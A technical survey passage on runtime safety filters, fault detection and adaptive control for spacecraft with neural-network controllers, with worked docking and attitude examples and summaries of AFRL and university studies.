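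When a command would take the spacecraft out of the safe set, a filter can either replace it with a command from a backup controller or change it just enough to keep the spacecraft inside. *STARS*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) fact sheet on one of its programmes, mentions both options.

### Switching to a backup controller

For a straight approach to a docking port, let r be the distance, v the closing speed and b the strongest braking acceleration. Stopping takes v²/(2b) metres, so the craft can stop in time if

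v² ≤ 2·b·r

With b = 0.01 m/s² and r = 50 m, the limit is 1 m/s. No larger safe set exists, because above this speed even full braking ends in a collision. Hobbs and colleagues use the same set as their running example.

The switching design, called the Simplex architecture, combines the learned controller with a backup controller, here full braking, and a monitor that chooses between them. Suppose the monitor acts once a second and the network commands full acceleration towards the port from 50 metres away. If the craft is moving at 0.98 m/s, a second later it would be 49.015 metres away and would need 49.005 metres to stop. The monitor allows the command because the craft could still stop with a centimetre to spare. At 0.99 m/s, the monitor switches to the brakes because accelerating for another second would leave the craft about a metre less than it needs to stop.

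A second later the network may regain control and accelerate again. This rapid switching wastes fuel and wears out valves. A "latched" filter avoids it by keeping the backup in control until a release condition is met, such as an operator having looked at the problem. InnoCube's shutdown monitor is a simple switch of the same general type.

For most spacecraft, nobody can write the safe set as a formula, so the filter can instead simulate the backup controller from the state that the proposed command would produce. It accepts the command if the simulated flight breaks no rule and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe. For a spacecraft near another one, that set can be a parking orbit, a closed ellipse around the target that the craft follows without using fuel. In one of the survey's simulations, a 50-kilogram craft with half-newton thrusters must stay at least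 500 metres from its target, and every backup plan ends on such an ellipse. One lap takes a full orbital period, about 102 minutes.

With this look-ahead version, the backup controller can be as opaque as the main one, because it only proposes plans and the filter checks each one by simulation. If a new proposal fails the check, the craft follows the last plan that passed. The guarantee is limited by the simulation's accuracy, and simulation errors grow with the length of the plan.

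### Changing each command as little as possible

A control barrier function replaces the switch with a gradual limit. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. In the docking example, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = r − v²/(2b)

The filter then limits how fast h may shrink:

h' ≥ −α·h

If α is 0.05 per second, the craft may use up at most 5 per cent of its spare distance, h, each second. This hardly restricts the network when h is large. At the edge of the safe region, where h is zero, h may not shrink at all, so the craft cannot cross the edge. Distance alone would not work as h, because its rate of change is the current speed, which no command can change instantly.

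At each step, the filter looks for the command u closest to the one the network chose:

minimize (u − u_network)², subject to h' ≥ −α·h and |u| ≤ b

This is a quadratic program, a simple kind of convex optimization. Here it even has a solution on paper. If u is the acceleration towards the port, h' equals −v·(1 + u/b), and the condition becomes

u ≤ b·(α·h/v − 1)

At 50 metres and 0.8 m/s, the craft needs 32 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 18 metres. The filter allows an acceleration of up to 0.00125 m/s². If the network commands 0.01 m/s², the filter passes only an eighth of that, whereas the Simplex monitor would have passed the whole command. At 1 m/s, the craft needs all 50 metres to stop, and the filter commands full braking, as the monitor would. A smaller α makes the filter act earlier and more gently, which also slows the approach.

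Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in this safe set, so the program always has a solution. With several barrier functions, designers must show that some command satisfies all the conditions at once. The rules in AFRL's STARS programme cover separation, speed, temperature, battery charge, antenna pointing and keeping sensors away from the Sun, among other things. If the solar panels and a sensitive camera face the same way, the charging rule and the camera rule can conflict. Each rule may be sound by itself, but the guarantee covers only states where the rules are compatible. In STARS, a limit on total fuel can't be written as a barrier function, so Hobbs and colleagues enforce it with a switch.

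### When the brakes weaken

Suppose a fault halves the braking acceleration to 0.005 m/s² just as the craft reaches 50 metres at 1 m/s. It now needs 100 metres to stop, so even with immediate full braking it reaches the port at about 0.7 m/s. The filter worked as designed, but its designer had computed the safe set for a healthy craft. For the weakened craft, that set contains states from which a collision is inevitable.

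One repair is to compute the set for the worst fault on the list. With b = 0.005, the limit at 50 metres falls from 1 to 0.71 m/s. The filter then tolerates the fault whenever it occurs, without anyone having to detect it. This slows every approach by a healthy craft. Braking along the limit from 50 metres takes 141 seconds instead of 100. The filter's predictions must also account for both the strong and the weak thruster, because a strong one is worse when the command is to accelerate. Hobbs and colleagues show that when the unknown enters the barrier condition linearly, checking its extreme values is enough.

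The other repair is to update b in the filter once software has estimated the damage. This has no drawback for a healthy craft, but it helps only if the fault occurs early enough. At 1 m/s, the update has to arrive at least 100 metres from the port. If detection takes 20 seconds, the fault must occur at least 120 metres away. Any closer, and the filter cannot prevent a collision even with the correct value of b. An uncertain estimate increases the distance needed. If the estimate is that the thrusters retain 40 to 60 per cent of their strength, the filter has to assume 40, and the craft needs 125 metres to stop.

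Weak brakes also can't be detected while a craft coasts towards the port, so a short test burn well before the last safe braking point can be worth the fuel. Without a test burn, an update cannot replace the safety margin close to the port. An update is most useful far from the port, where it can slow a damaged craft before it is in danger.

Some filters are less sensitive to a weak actuator. One example is a filter that keeps InnoCube from turning faster than 20 degrees per second. If outside torques are negligible, commanding zero torque never speeds up rotation about a single axis, so the filter always has a safe command that doesn't depend on the wheel's strength. The guarantee therefore holds even if the wheel is at half strength. But in docking, the safe command is to brake, and a fault can make that impossible.

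Hobbs and colleagues report that STARS researchers have also designed a filter for faults that abruptly change the state of a craft with a turning-rate limit. A filter can allow for such a jump by subtracting it from the limit. If the worst listed fault can add 3 degrees per second at once, a filter that holds InnoCube below 17 degrees per second keeps it below 20 after one such fault. InnoCube then needs a working actuator to slow it to below 17 again before the next fault.

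### Safe sets as a game

The docking example has so far assumed no disturbance. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability models the disturbance as an opponent, as H-infinity control does, but the opponent's goal is to force the craft into a forbidden state rather than to increase the total error.

Let ℓ(x) be the distance to the port in state x. The controller tries to keep the smallest distance ever reached as large as possible, and the disturbance tries to make it as small as possible. If both play perfectly, the result is the value V(x), and the safe set consists of all states where V is not negative. V satisfies

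min { ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) } = 0

where f gives the motion of the craft under command u and disturbance d. The equation describes two cases. Either the craft is at its closest point now, so V equals the present distance, or the closest point is still to come and V stays constant while both sides play their best moves.

Suppose the disturbance can push the docking craft towards the port with up to 0.002 m/s². Its best move is to push as hard as it can, and the controller's is to brake fully. The net braking is 0.008 m/s², which gives

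V = r − v²/(2·0.008)

for an approaching craft. At 50 metres the speed limit is now 0.89 m/s instead of 1. A designer can put a fault into the same game by letting the opponent choose the strength of the thrusters between 50 and 100 per cent. The opponent always chooses 50 when the craft brakes, and the speed limit falls accordingly.

This method gives the largest set that a controller can defend against the stated opponent, and V can also serve as the barrier function in a filter. The docking example is simple enough to have a formula, but usually a computer has to solve the equation at every point of a grid. With 100 values per variable, a grid over distance and speed has 10,000 points. A craft that moves in a plane has four variables and needs 100 million points. In three dimensions it has six variables and needs a trillion points, which take about 8 terabytes to store V once. Halving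 the spacing of that grid multiplies the number of points by 64. Attitude and turning rates add six more variables, which brings the total to 10²⁴ points at the original spacing.

Designers therefore often use a smaller set that they can compute instead of the largest one. A look-ahead filter can surround each simulated backup flight with a box that contains every state the disturbance could produce. The survey describes a way to compute such a box for a system with n variables from a single simulation with 2n variables. The filter then checks the corners of the box, which number 64 for a system with six variables. The boxes are larger than necessary, so the filter rejects some safe commands.

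STARS researchers used this technique to build a filter that keeps a sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone. In a test at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person used a joystick to send unverified commands to a platform with five degrees of freedom. Hobbs and colleagues report that the filter kept the sensor out of the cone. A person with a joystick is a good stand-in for an untrusted policy because nobody can model what the person will do next.

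### Shields for satellite schedules

Some learned controllers choose tasks instead of torques. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, trained a policy for a small satellite that chooses among three actions: drift, charge the battery, or slow the reaction wheels. In training, an empty battery or a wheel at its speed limit ended the simulation with a penalty. Such a penalty makes failures rarer, but nothing prevents the policy from choosing the wrong action in orbit.

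A shield prevents failures by removing, before each decision, every action that could lead to one. The policy then chooses from the actions that remain. Suppose a satellite must keep its battery above 20 per cent and is about to spend 40 minutes in the Earth's shadow. Every ten minutes in shadow, it uses 2 per cent of its battery if it idles and 5 per cent if it takes images. Taking images for the first ten minutes and then idling uses 11 per cent, so the shield permits images at the start only if the battery is above 31 per cent. A satellite that enters the shadow with less than 28 per cent will break the rule whatever it does, so the shield has to act earlier, by forcing it to charge while it is still in sunlight.

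How much a shield interferes depends on the policy. Whitney and Melville cite a simulation study by Bajenaru, Herrmann and others in which a learned imaging policy never activated its safety system, while a rule-based policy had an activation rate of 6.85 per cent. The learned policy also imaged slightly more targets, with an average of 34.09 compared with 33.77. A filter can therefore remain inactive if the policy has learned to stay away from the safety limits. But zero activations don't show whether the safety system would work if the policy needed it.

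### Drones in place of spacecraft

AFRL tested its barrier filters on small drones that imitated spacecraft motion inside a cage. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained without the filter, to fly around a satellite and inspect 99 points on it. The simulated craft weighed 12 kilograms and had 1 newton of thrust per axis. Most runs with the filter scaled 65 metres in space down to 1 metre in the cage.

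The filter's collision rule was the braking condition from above, with 0.078 m/s² of braking and a minimum separation of 10 metres between centres. The filter also enforced a speed limit of the same form as the one in the docking benchmark. At 50 metres, the speed limit allows 0.3 m/s, while the collision rule alone would allow 2.5 m/s. From 0.3 m/s, the craft can stop within 0.6 metres, or 1.2 metres at half thrust, and it has 40 metres available. A speed limit this low protects against weak thrusters more than any refinement of the braking formula would.

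No program in the 2026 competition could prove that the docking network obeys such a limit. The thrusters in this model can brake tens of times harder than the limit requires, so a filter can enforce the limit on any network, apart from small overshoots between steps. With the filter, one short inequality replaces the proof about the network.

To test the collision rule, the team replaced the network with a controller that steered straight at the target. When the filter used simulated positions, the simulated craft stopped at 10 metres, but the real drone strayed across the 10-metre line because the filter did not receive its measured position. When the team fed that position back to the filter, both the simulated and measured positions crossed the line, and the craft settled near it instead of continuing to the target. The barrier condition also applies outside the safe set, where it requires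 commands that lead back in. As a remedy, Dunlap and colleagues suggest a barrier function that allows for disturbances.

According to the later programme overview, the system stayed on task "while adhering to safety constraints". In the detailed results, however, the craft crossed the safety boundary with real measurements, although the theorem guarantees that it never will. The test does show that the filter's failures are mild, which matters in practice but is not the property that was proved.

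Measurement noise also made the network's thrust commands jitter. Twice, the path drifted so close to the cage wall that a second filter, on board the drone, had to intervene. That filter used a model of the drone instead of the spacecraft, and protected the hardware while the researchers tested the first filter.

### Fast enough for a space processor

A barrier filter has to solve its optimization problem on the spacecraft's processor at every step. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, by Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), measures how long this takes on the Unibap iX10, a radiation-tolerant processor. They ran the inspection network and several filters, with 10,000 cases for each setting. They estimate that the task needs at most 10 commands per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each.

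| Software on the iX10 | Typical time (ms) | Longest observed (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Barrier filter | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Look-ahead filter, 2 simulated steps | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Look-ahead filter, 20 simulated steps | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Discrete-time filter | 4 to 15 | 60,000 (cut-off) |

The network and the barrier filter together never took more than 2 milliseconds to run. The discrete-time filter checks the state at the end of a long control step, which makes its condition nonlinear, so it needs a general solver. The solver usually finished in milliseconds, but sometimes it was still running when the test stopped it after 60 seconds. A docking craft moving at 1 m/s would travel 60 metres in that time, more than its whole braking distance.

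Three commercial boards were slower, partly because they ran the software in Python. The barrier filter typically took 3 to 7 milliseconds on them, but one case on the smallest board took 148 milliseconds. That case contradicts Dunlap and colleagues' conclusion that every filter except the discrete-time one meets the 100-millisecond limit. They also note that the longest observed time is not a proven worst case. A filter therefore needs a timer that issues the backup command if the solver is late. The tests did not include radiation-hardened processors, the slowest kind, which long missions in high orbits may require.

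### What the filter depends on

A filter acts on measurements, and no argument about the safe set makes up for false ones. If the range sensor reads 50 metres when the true distance is 40, the filter allows 1 m/s and the craft hits the port at 0.45 m/s even with full braking. A known bound on the error repairs this. If the distance may be wrong by up to 5 metres and the speed by up to 0.05 m/s, the filter can require

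(v + 0.05)² ≤ 2·b·(r − 5)

which lowers the limit at a measured 50 metres to 0.90 m/s. A sensor that is stuck or under an opponent's control has no such bound. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate monitor that looks for missing, outdated or implausible data before the filter acts on them.

The right response when this monitor finds a failure depends on whether a pilot can take over. The F-16's system must not start a recovery if one of its supporting subsystems has failed, because a false reading could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. In most cases, a conscious pilot can still fly the aircraft. A spacecraft that bypasses its filter leaves an untrusted network in sole control, so it is usually better to switch to a backup that does not need the failed sensor, if the spacecraft has one.

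A filter can also keep a craft safe while preventing it from completing its task. In one drone test, the filter intervened so often to enforce speed limits that the craft flew a tighter path and missed some of the points it was meant to inspect. It also used less fuel, with 10 m/s less total velocity change. Designers can reduce the interference by making the safe set as large as the model allows or by training the policy under the same limits, but guaranteeing that the task gets done requires a separate proof.

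A filter with a margin for every conceivable fault may interfere so much that its users switch it off, which would undermine safety. During the development of the F-16's system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The system's requirements therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. The interface AFRL designed for satellite operators also lets them turn off individual rules.

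STARS researchers found that policies trained with a safety filter came to depend on it in risky states, because the filter prevented crashes that the policies never learned to avoid themselves. The safety guarantee still holds as long as the filter works. But if an operator disables a rule or a sensor fault disables the filter, such a policy may be more dangerous than one trained without a filter. To reduce this dependence, the researchers lower the reward each time the filter intervenes, so that the policy learns to avoid risky states.

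The hardest problem in a close approach is that the craft may have nowhere safe to go. A craft at rest 10 metres directly ahead of its target, in the same circular orbit, can stay there without thrust. If it were at rest 10 metres above the target, it would drift about 6 metres farther away within ten minutes. Both are acceptable places to wait, but the craft needs its thrusters to stop there. Once the latches begin to close, backing away can damage both craft, so the survey adds an interlock that blocks the backup manoeuvre while the two are connected.

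If the thrusters may fail completely, b is zero and no positive closing speed on a direct course is safe. The STARS rules therefore require that the craft's motion without thrust not lead to a collision. The craft can follow this rule for most of the approach by aiming to one side of the target. To dock, it eventually has to aim at the port, and from then on its only protection against total thrust failure is a low speed. At 0.2 m/s, it hits the port with about a twelfth of the energy of the half-braked collision at 0.7 m/s.

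## Detecting a fault and changing the controller

After a thruster weakens, a docking filter needs the new braking strength before the craft passes its last safe braking point. To supply it, software must detect the fault, identify the faulty part and estimate the damage. The software can also use this estimate to divide commands among the healthy actuators or adjust the controller.

### Two numbers for a faulty actuator

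Engineers usually describe a faulty actuator by its effectiveness η and its bias c:

delivered torque = η·u + c

A healthy wheel has η = 1 and c = 0. The half-torque wheel has η = 0.5, a dead wheel has η = 0 and c = 0, and a wheel stuck at a fixed output has η = 0 and c equal to that output. *Planning for an Uncertain Future* (Ragan, 2025), a Caltech doctoral thesis, uses this model for thrusters and a matching one for sensors. The model assumes that both numbers stay constant or change slowly. An actuator that pushes unpredictably needs the methods in the next section.

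The one-axis satellite now obeys

J·α = η·u + c + d

Wheel bias and outside disturbance enter the equations of motion only as a sum, so it is impossible to tell a constant wheel bias from a constant outside torque by observing the motion alone.

A passive fault-tolerant controller stays the same after a fault and must meet its requirement for every η and c on the list, as in the earlier proof of the 0.31-degree bound. An active fault-tolerant controller changes once software detects the fault. It can therefore perform better on a healthy craft, but detection takes time and can go wrong. Until the change takes effect, the old controller flies the damaged craft, so even an active design depends on some passive tolerance.

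### From residual to alarm

Detection starts from a residual, the difference between a measurement and the value that a model predicts. On the one-axis satellite, software can calculate the total torque from the measured change in turning rate and subtract the torque it expected:

r = J·(change in rate per second) − u − d_model

Here d_model is the predictable part of the disturbance, such as InnoCube's magnetic torque once engineers have measured the satellite's magnetism. Without a fault, r contains only noise. A fault shifts r by (η − 1)·u + c. For example, a wheel that delivers half the commanded torque shifts r by −14 micronewton-metres (µN·m) when the command is 28 µN·m, but does not shift it when the command is zero.

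Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 7 µN·m, and independent from one second to the next. If the software raises an alarm whenever r is more than 3σ from zero, noise alone will trigger it in 0.27 per cent of checks. With one check per second, that means a false alarm about every six minutes on average. If the software responds to an alarm by doubling the wheel's commands, it will soon double the commands of a healthy wheel.

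A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The delays below are for a fault that shifts the residual by 2σ, like the half-torque wheel above.

| Threshold | One false alarm every | Average delay | Delay in 99 of 100 cases, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 6 minutes | 6 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 4σ | 4.4 hours | 44 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| 5σ | 20 days | 12 minutes | 57 minutes |

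The deadline T in a resilience claim must cover the detection delay as well as the time the new controller needs to settle, because the fault does damage before it is detected. The docking craft, moving at 1 m/s with half its braking strength, needs 100 metres to stop, and each second of delay adds another metre. Suppose it fires its thrusters often enough for the fault to shift the residual by 2σ. With a 3σ threshold, the fault must then occur at least 127 metres from the port for the craft to stop in time in 99 per cent of cases. This distance rises to 300 metres with a 4σ threshold and 3.5 kilometres with a 5σ threshold.

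Averaging gives a better compromise. The mean of 25 residuals has a standard deviation of 1.4 µN·m. If the software compares this mean with a threshold of 7 µN·m every 25 seconds, it raises a false alarm about every 17 months. The chance that it fails to detect a shift of 14 µN·m within 50 seconds is less than one in a million. To catch large faults sooner, designers can add a second test on single residuals with a high threshold. The misfiring thruster's 1,500 µN·m would exceed a 6σ threshold of 42 µN·m at the first check.

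Averaging does not remove errors in the model, and these often limit how low the threshold can be set. Pandey and colleagues built a detector that estimates a reaction wheel's friction. In simulation, it found friction faults in 3 to 10 minutes and missed only the smallest ones. But it raised false alarms when one friction parameter in its model was wrong by more than 3 per cent, or another by about 1 per cent. Because a wheel's friction changes over years of use, they suggest either using a more detailed model or running the detector for only part of the mission.

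They also trained a neural network to detect a degrading star tracker, a camera that determines attitude from the stars. The network detected increased noise in 30 to 145 seconds, compared with 14 to 21 minutes for the standard checks, and found slow drifts that those checks never flagged. The team had to retrain it on data from the final simulator to get these results, and a real satellite would differ from that simulator too. The speed comparison is incomplete because the paper reports no false-alarm rates, and lowering any detector's threshold makes it faster.

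### Finding the faulty part and sharing out its work

An alarm shows that something is wrong, and isolation means finding out what. If the x-axis residual shifts, the cause could be the x wheel, the x gyroscope or an outside torque. The wheel's speed sensor helps narrow this down. If the wheel speeds up less than commanded, the wheel is at fault. If it speeds up correctly but the gyroscope shows too little rotation, the wheel is probably healthy. A gyroscope fault and an outside torque can still look alike, and telling them apart requires a second attitude sensor.

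Once the software knows the faulty wheel, it can distribute the work differently. Suppose a satellite has InnoCube's three wheels on the x, y and z axes, plus an identical fourth wheel tilted equally towards all three. Each unit of torque from the fourth wheel gives 0.577 units about each axis. The controller asks for a torque vector τ, and a separate step, control allocation, finds wheel commands u that satisfy

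B·E·u = τ

The matrix B contains the wheels' directions, and E contains their effectiveness. With four wheels and three axes, many commands produce the same torque. A common choice is the command with the smallest sum of squares. For a torque of 1,000 µN·m about x, this command assigns 833 to the x wheel, −167 to each of the y and z wheels, and 289 to the tilted wheel.

Now the x wheel fails completely. The only way left to produce 1,000 µN·m about x is for the tilted wheel to deliver 1,732 µN·m while the y and z wheels deliver −1,000 each to cancel its torque about those axes. The controller still commands 1,000 µN·m about x and the wheels still produce it, so any proof about the controller remains valid. But each wheel can deliver at most 2,000 µN·m, so the satellite can now produce no more than 1,155 µN·m about x. If the controller commands more than that, the proof no longer applies.

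The real InnoCube has no fourth wheel. With two wheels, a satellite can still turn about the third axis indirectly, because a quarter turn about x, a turn about y and a quarter turn back about x add up to a turn about z. Pandey and colleagues simulated a control law for two wheels that kept a geostationary satellite pointed at the Earth to within milliradians for a full orbit. The simulation included no outside disturbances. The law can start only after the failed wheel has stopped spinning and the satellite's total angular momentum is close to zero, so it works as a recovery mode but cannot take over in the middle of a manoeuvre.

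### Adapting without a diagnosis

Adaptive control skips the alarm. It adjusts the controller continuously, in the direction that reduces the tracking error. Let s be the difference between the satellite's turning rate and a desired rate ω_ref. If the wheel were healthy, the torque

τ = J·(ω_ref' − a·s)

would make s shrink exponentially at rate a. The wheel has an unknown effectiveness η, so the controller commands u = q·τ instead. The ideal correction factor q is 1/η, or 2 for the half-torque wheel. Since nobody knows η, the software starts at q = 1 and updates it by

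q' = −γ·s·τ

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the satellite lags behind while the controller pushes it forward, s is negative and τ is positive, so q rises and the commands grow stronger.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function that adds the error in q to the tracking error:

V = ½·J·s² + (η/2γ)·(q − 1/η)²

When one differentiates V, the equation of motion contributes a term η·(q − 1/η)·τ·s, which could have either sign. The update law contributes the same term with a minus sign, and the two cancel. What remains is

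V' = −a·J·s²

V therefore never rises, so s and q stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the total of s² over time is finite and s must converge to zero. The proof requires η to be constant and positive but doesn't depend on its value, so it doesn't cover a dead wheel or one whose sign is reversed.

Nothing in V' forces q towards 1/η, and q stops changing once s is zero. Suppose the satellite has to stop turning from 1 degree per second with the half-torque wheel, and γ·J is 0.2 in units of degrees and seconds. In the exact solution of the equations, q rises from 1 to 1.18. The satellite stops completely, although this q corresponds to a wheel with 85 per cent effectiveness and the true value is 50. From a start at 2 degrees per second, the estimate ends at 62 per cent, and from 3 it ends at 47 per cent.

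This is harmless when the satellite only has to stop, but not when a safety filter relies on the estimate. A docking filter that assumed 85 per cent of full braking would allow an approach speed of 0.92 m/s at 50 metres, but the weakened craft can stop within that distance only from 0.71 m/s or less. The estimate becomes reliable only under persistent excitation, which means that the desired motion keeps changing enough to reveal any wrong value of q. For example, if the satellite has to swing back and forth, a wrong estimate of q keeps causing errors until it reaches the correct value of 2.

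The proof also doesn't limit how long the error takes to fade, and its bound on the error before then is weak. If the wheel drops to half strength while the satellite is tracking perfectly, the proof guarantees only that s will not exceed 1.6 degrees per second before it fades. Faster adaptation lowers this bound but makes the controller more sensitive to noise. Measurement noise also slowly drives q upwards without limit when the desired rate is constant, because q' then equals γ·J·a·s², which is never negative.

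L1 adaptive control allows fast adaptation by passing the correction through a low-pass filter. Pandey and colleagues added it to a simulated EarthCARE satellite with faulty wheel torque. For the largest constant fault, it reduced the roll error from 0.0068 to 0.0009 degrees but raised the pitch error from 0.0001 to 0.0006 degrees. With the fastest drift they tried, the simulation diverged. They had not fully tuned the adaptive controller, and they conclude that it will have an advantage only in cases that a well-tuned conventional controller cannot handle.

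### Networks that keep learning in flight

The same argument extends from one adjustable number to a whole network. Warren Dixon's group at the University of Florida has developed controllers in which a network Φ with weights θ estimates the unknown forces on a machine and the controller subtracts them. *LyLA-Therm*, a 2025 paper on such controllers, contrasts them with networks trained in advance, whose fixed weights cannot respond to errors in flight. One of the update laws in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) has the form

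θ' = proj(γ·Φ'ᵀ·error − γ·ρ·θ)

The matrix Φ' gives the change in the network's output per unit of change in each weight, so every weight moves in proportion to its influence on the error. In the one-axis law, τ has this role. The other two parts limit how far the weights drift. The term with ρ, called leakage, pulls the weights back towards zero, and the projection "proj" stops them at a preset limit.

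Patil, Griffis and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control*, added a second error signal that compares the network's prediction with an estimate of the machine's acceleration. They proved that the tracking error and the error in the weights end up within fixed bounds. Under persistent excitation, both errors shrink exponentially towards a small region around zero. The network's predictions can then replace missing measurements during a short sensor outage. The team tested this in simulation on a robot arm and an underwater vehicle. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) includes a worked exercise that compares two such composite methods on a satellite attitude controller.

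Several assumptions limit how far the proof applies to a damaged spacecraft. It assumes that the spacecraft has enough actuators to push in every direction, which excludes the satellite with two wheels. It also assumes that there is a single best set of weights. Patil and colleagues note that, although a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, the theorem that establishes this does not specify how large the network must be.

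For actuator faults, the most important assumption is that the strength of each command's effect is known. The network learns forces that depend on position and speed, so it can learn extra friction or a constant bias c. The proof does not cover the torque missing from a weak wheel, (1 − η)·u, because that torque depends on the command u. Handling such a fault requires a separate estimate of η, as in the one-axis law.

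*System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) relaxes the need for constant movement by storing past measurements and using them in every update. After a fault, those measurements still describe the healthy craft, so the software would have to discard them. To do so, it would need the fault detection that adaptive control was supposed to make unnecessary.

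### Manoeuvres that reveal the fault

The test burn suggested earlier for the docking craft is a simple example of active diagnosis, in which a craft chooses manoeuvres whose outcome depends on which fault it has. Such a manoeuvre can cause a collision if the craft is near another object.

Ragan, Riviere and colleagues (2024) present the s-FEAST algorithm in *Online tree-based planning for active spacecraft fault estimation and collision avoidance*. It starts from a list of possible faults, 40 in the simulations. For each fault, it runs a separate filter that estimates the craft's position and velocity as if that fault were present. After every measurement, it raises the probability of the faults whose filters predicted the measurement well and lowers that of the others.

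Suppose a thruster is either healthy or dead, with a probability of 50 per cent each. While the craft coasts, it moves the same way in either case, so the probabilities don't change. The controller then commands a short burn that would change the speed by twice the measurement noise if the thruster were healthy. If the measured speed does not change, the probability that the thruster is dead rises to 88 per cent. A second attempt with the same result raises it to 98 per cent.

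s-FEAST chooses the next burn using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures and explores the promising ones most. Each simulated future alternates between a thruster command and a measurement the craft might receive, and s-FEAST updates the fault probabilities after each step. The reward for a step is the sum of the squared fault probabilities, which is 1/40 when all 40 faults are equally likely and 1 when a single fault has probability 1.

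The same reward also accounts for safety. At each simulated step, the algorithm draws 100 possible positions and calculates how far each is from violating a safety limit. For a required 90 per cent probability of staying within the limit, the margin's average must be at least 3.2 times its standard deviation. This test follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, so it is usually stricter than necessary. If the margin is Gaussian, the test requires a probability of 99.9 per cent.

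A step that fails the safety test scores 0. In a four-step plan, each safe step scores between 0.8 and 1, so a plan with four safe steps scores at least 3.2, while a plan with an unsafe step scores at most 3. The planner therefore ranks any safe plan above any unsafe one, however informative the unsafe one is.

Ragan proves that the search converges to the best plan under this conservative safety test as the number of simulated futures grows. The proof assumes that a safe plan exists, that the true fault is on the list and does not change, and that the filters calculate the probabilities correctly. The 90 per cent safety requirement applies to each step separately. If the risks at ten steps were independent and all at the limit, the chance of surviving all ten would be 35 per cent, but in practice a craft is near an obstacle for only a few steps.

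The team tested s-FEAST on an air-bearing robot like the one in the Neural-Rendezvous tests. The robot was heading for a model comet, and both of its braking thrusters had failed. It identified the fault, turned around and braked with other thrusters, without a collision. It had 0.78 seconds for each decision, in which a laptop-class processor could simulate about 85 futures. The team first had to calibrate the model for friction on the floor, which a craft in orbit would not have.

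Simulations tested this in two cases, with 1,000 trials each. In both, the craft starts 10 metres from an obstacle and moves towards it at 1 m/s. In the first case, its braking thrusters are dead. In the second, they have lost 80 per cent of their thrust, and the forward thrusters are stuck on at 10 per cent. The table gives the share of trials in which the craft stayed safe throughout.

| Method | Dead braking thrusters | Weak braking thrusters, forward thrusters stuck on |
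|---|---|---|
| s-FEAST, 200 simulated futures | 77.8% | 84.9% |
| s-FEAST, 80 simulated futures | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Barrier function | 39.7% | 3.6% |
| Trajectory optimization | 35.4% | 0.1% |
| Most informative next step | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The barrier method treated the most likely fault as certain and stayed passive until a collision was near. By then its model was wrong, and its guarantee did not apply. The last method looked only one step ahead for both safety and information. In a separate run at 2 m/s, s-FEAST steered to one side of the obstacle before identifying the fault, which it did by the third step. It then needed seven more steps to turn and stop.

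Even s-FEAST did not reach 90 per cent in these cases. The proof does not guarantee that it will, because 200 simulated futures are far from infinitely many, and because a craft already on a collision course may have no safe plan. In an easier case, the craft started at rest and stayed safe in at least 90 per cent of trials. The method suits faults that leave minutes to respond. If only seconds remain, Ragan recommends switching to a backup system without waiting for a diagnosis.

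### When the controller is a network

Detection and allocation sit outside the controller. The residual depends on the command and the resulting motion, so the command can come from a neural network or a hand-written rule. Allocation needs only the torque that the controller outputs. Adaptive control also works with a neural network if it forms an inner loop. The network sets a turning rate, and the adaptive law makes the satellite follow it.

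The network can still respond badly to the changed craft. Suppose it learned to stop a turn with 2,000 µN·m of torque about x. From 10 degrees per second, the satellite then needs 18.3 degrees to stop, so the network starts braking about that far from the target. After the x wheel has failed and the software has redistributed the commands, only 1,155 µN·m is available. The satellite passes its target at 6.5 degrees per second and overshoots by 13 degrees. The software redistributed the commands correctly, but the network braked too late because it still used the timing it had learned for the healthy craft. A safety filter with the updated torque limit would start braking 31.7 degrees before the target and prevent the overshoot.

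After a fault, a network that receives wheel speeds may also get a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, such as a stationary x wheel on a satellite turning quickly about x. Designers can avoid this risk by giving the network only the satellite's attitude and turning rate, or by including damaged craft in its training, which a later section covers.

The adaptive inner loop also leaves a gap in the proof. In the earlier scalar example, the proof about the network tolerates an unwanted turning rate of up to 0.395 degrees per second, but the adaptive law guarantees only that the rate error stays below 1.6 degrees per second after the wheel weakens. The two proofs therefore can't be combined to guarantee the satellite's behavior, although it may still behave well. To close the gap, the law would have to adapt about 16 times faster.

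Another approach is to change the network. *Real-Time Learning Based Planning for Autonomous Rendezvous in Space* (Kumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) extends Neural-Rendezvous to handle weak thrusters. The method multiplies the network's three outputs by a 3-by-3 matrix, initially the identity, and leaves all other weights unchanged. When the craft strays too far from the trajectory it would fly without faults, the software fits one matrix to the recent motion and then a second that compensates for the first. Both fits are linear regressions, which an onboard computer can solve quickly. If the thrusters deliver 70, 60 and 80 per cent of their commands along the three axes, an ideal correction multiplies the commands by 1.43, 1.67 and 1.25.

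In simulation, a craft had two hours to fly from 100 metres away to a point 5 metres from a satellite in geostationary orbit. Averaged over 100 trials, it missed this point by 1.33 metres without a fault. With thrusters weakened as above for the whole flight, it missed by 24.79 metres without adaptation and 3.05 metres with it. When the fault began after 1,000 seconds and the software had to detect it, the craft missed by 4.29 metres. Adaptation removes most of the error, but a 4-metre miss is large for a craft meant to arrive 5 metres from the satellite.

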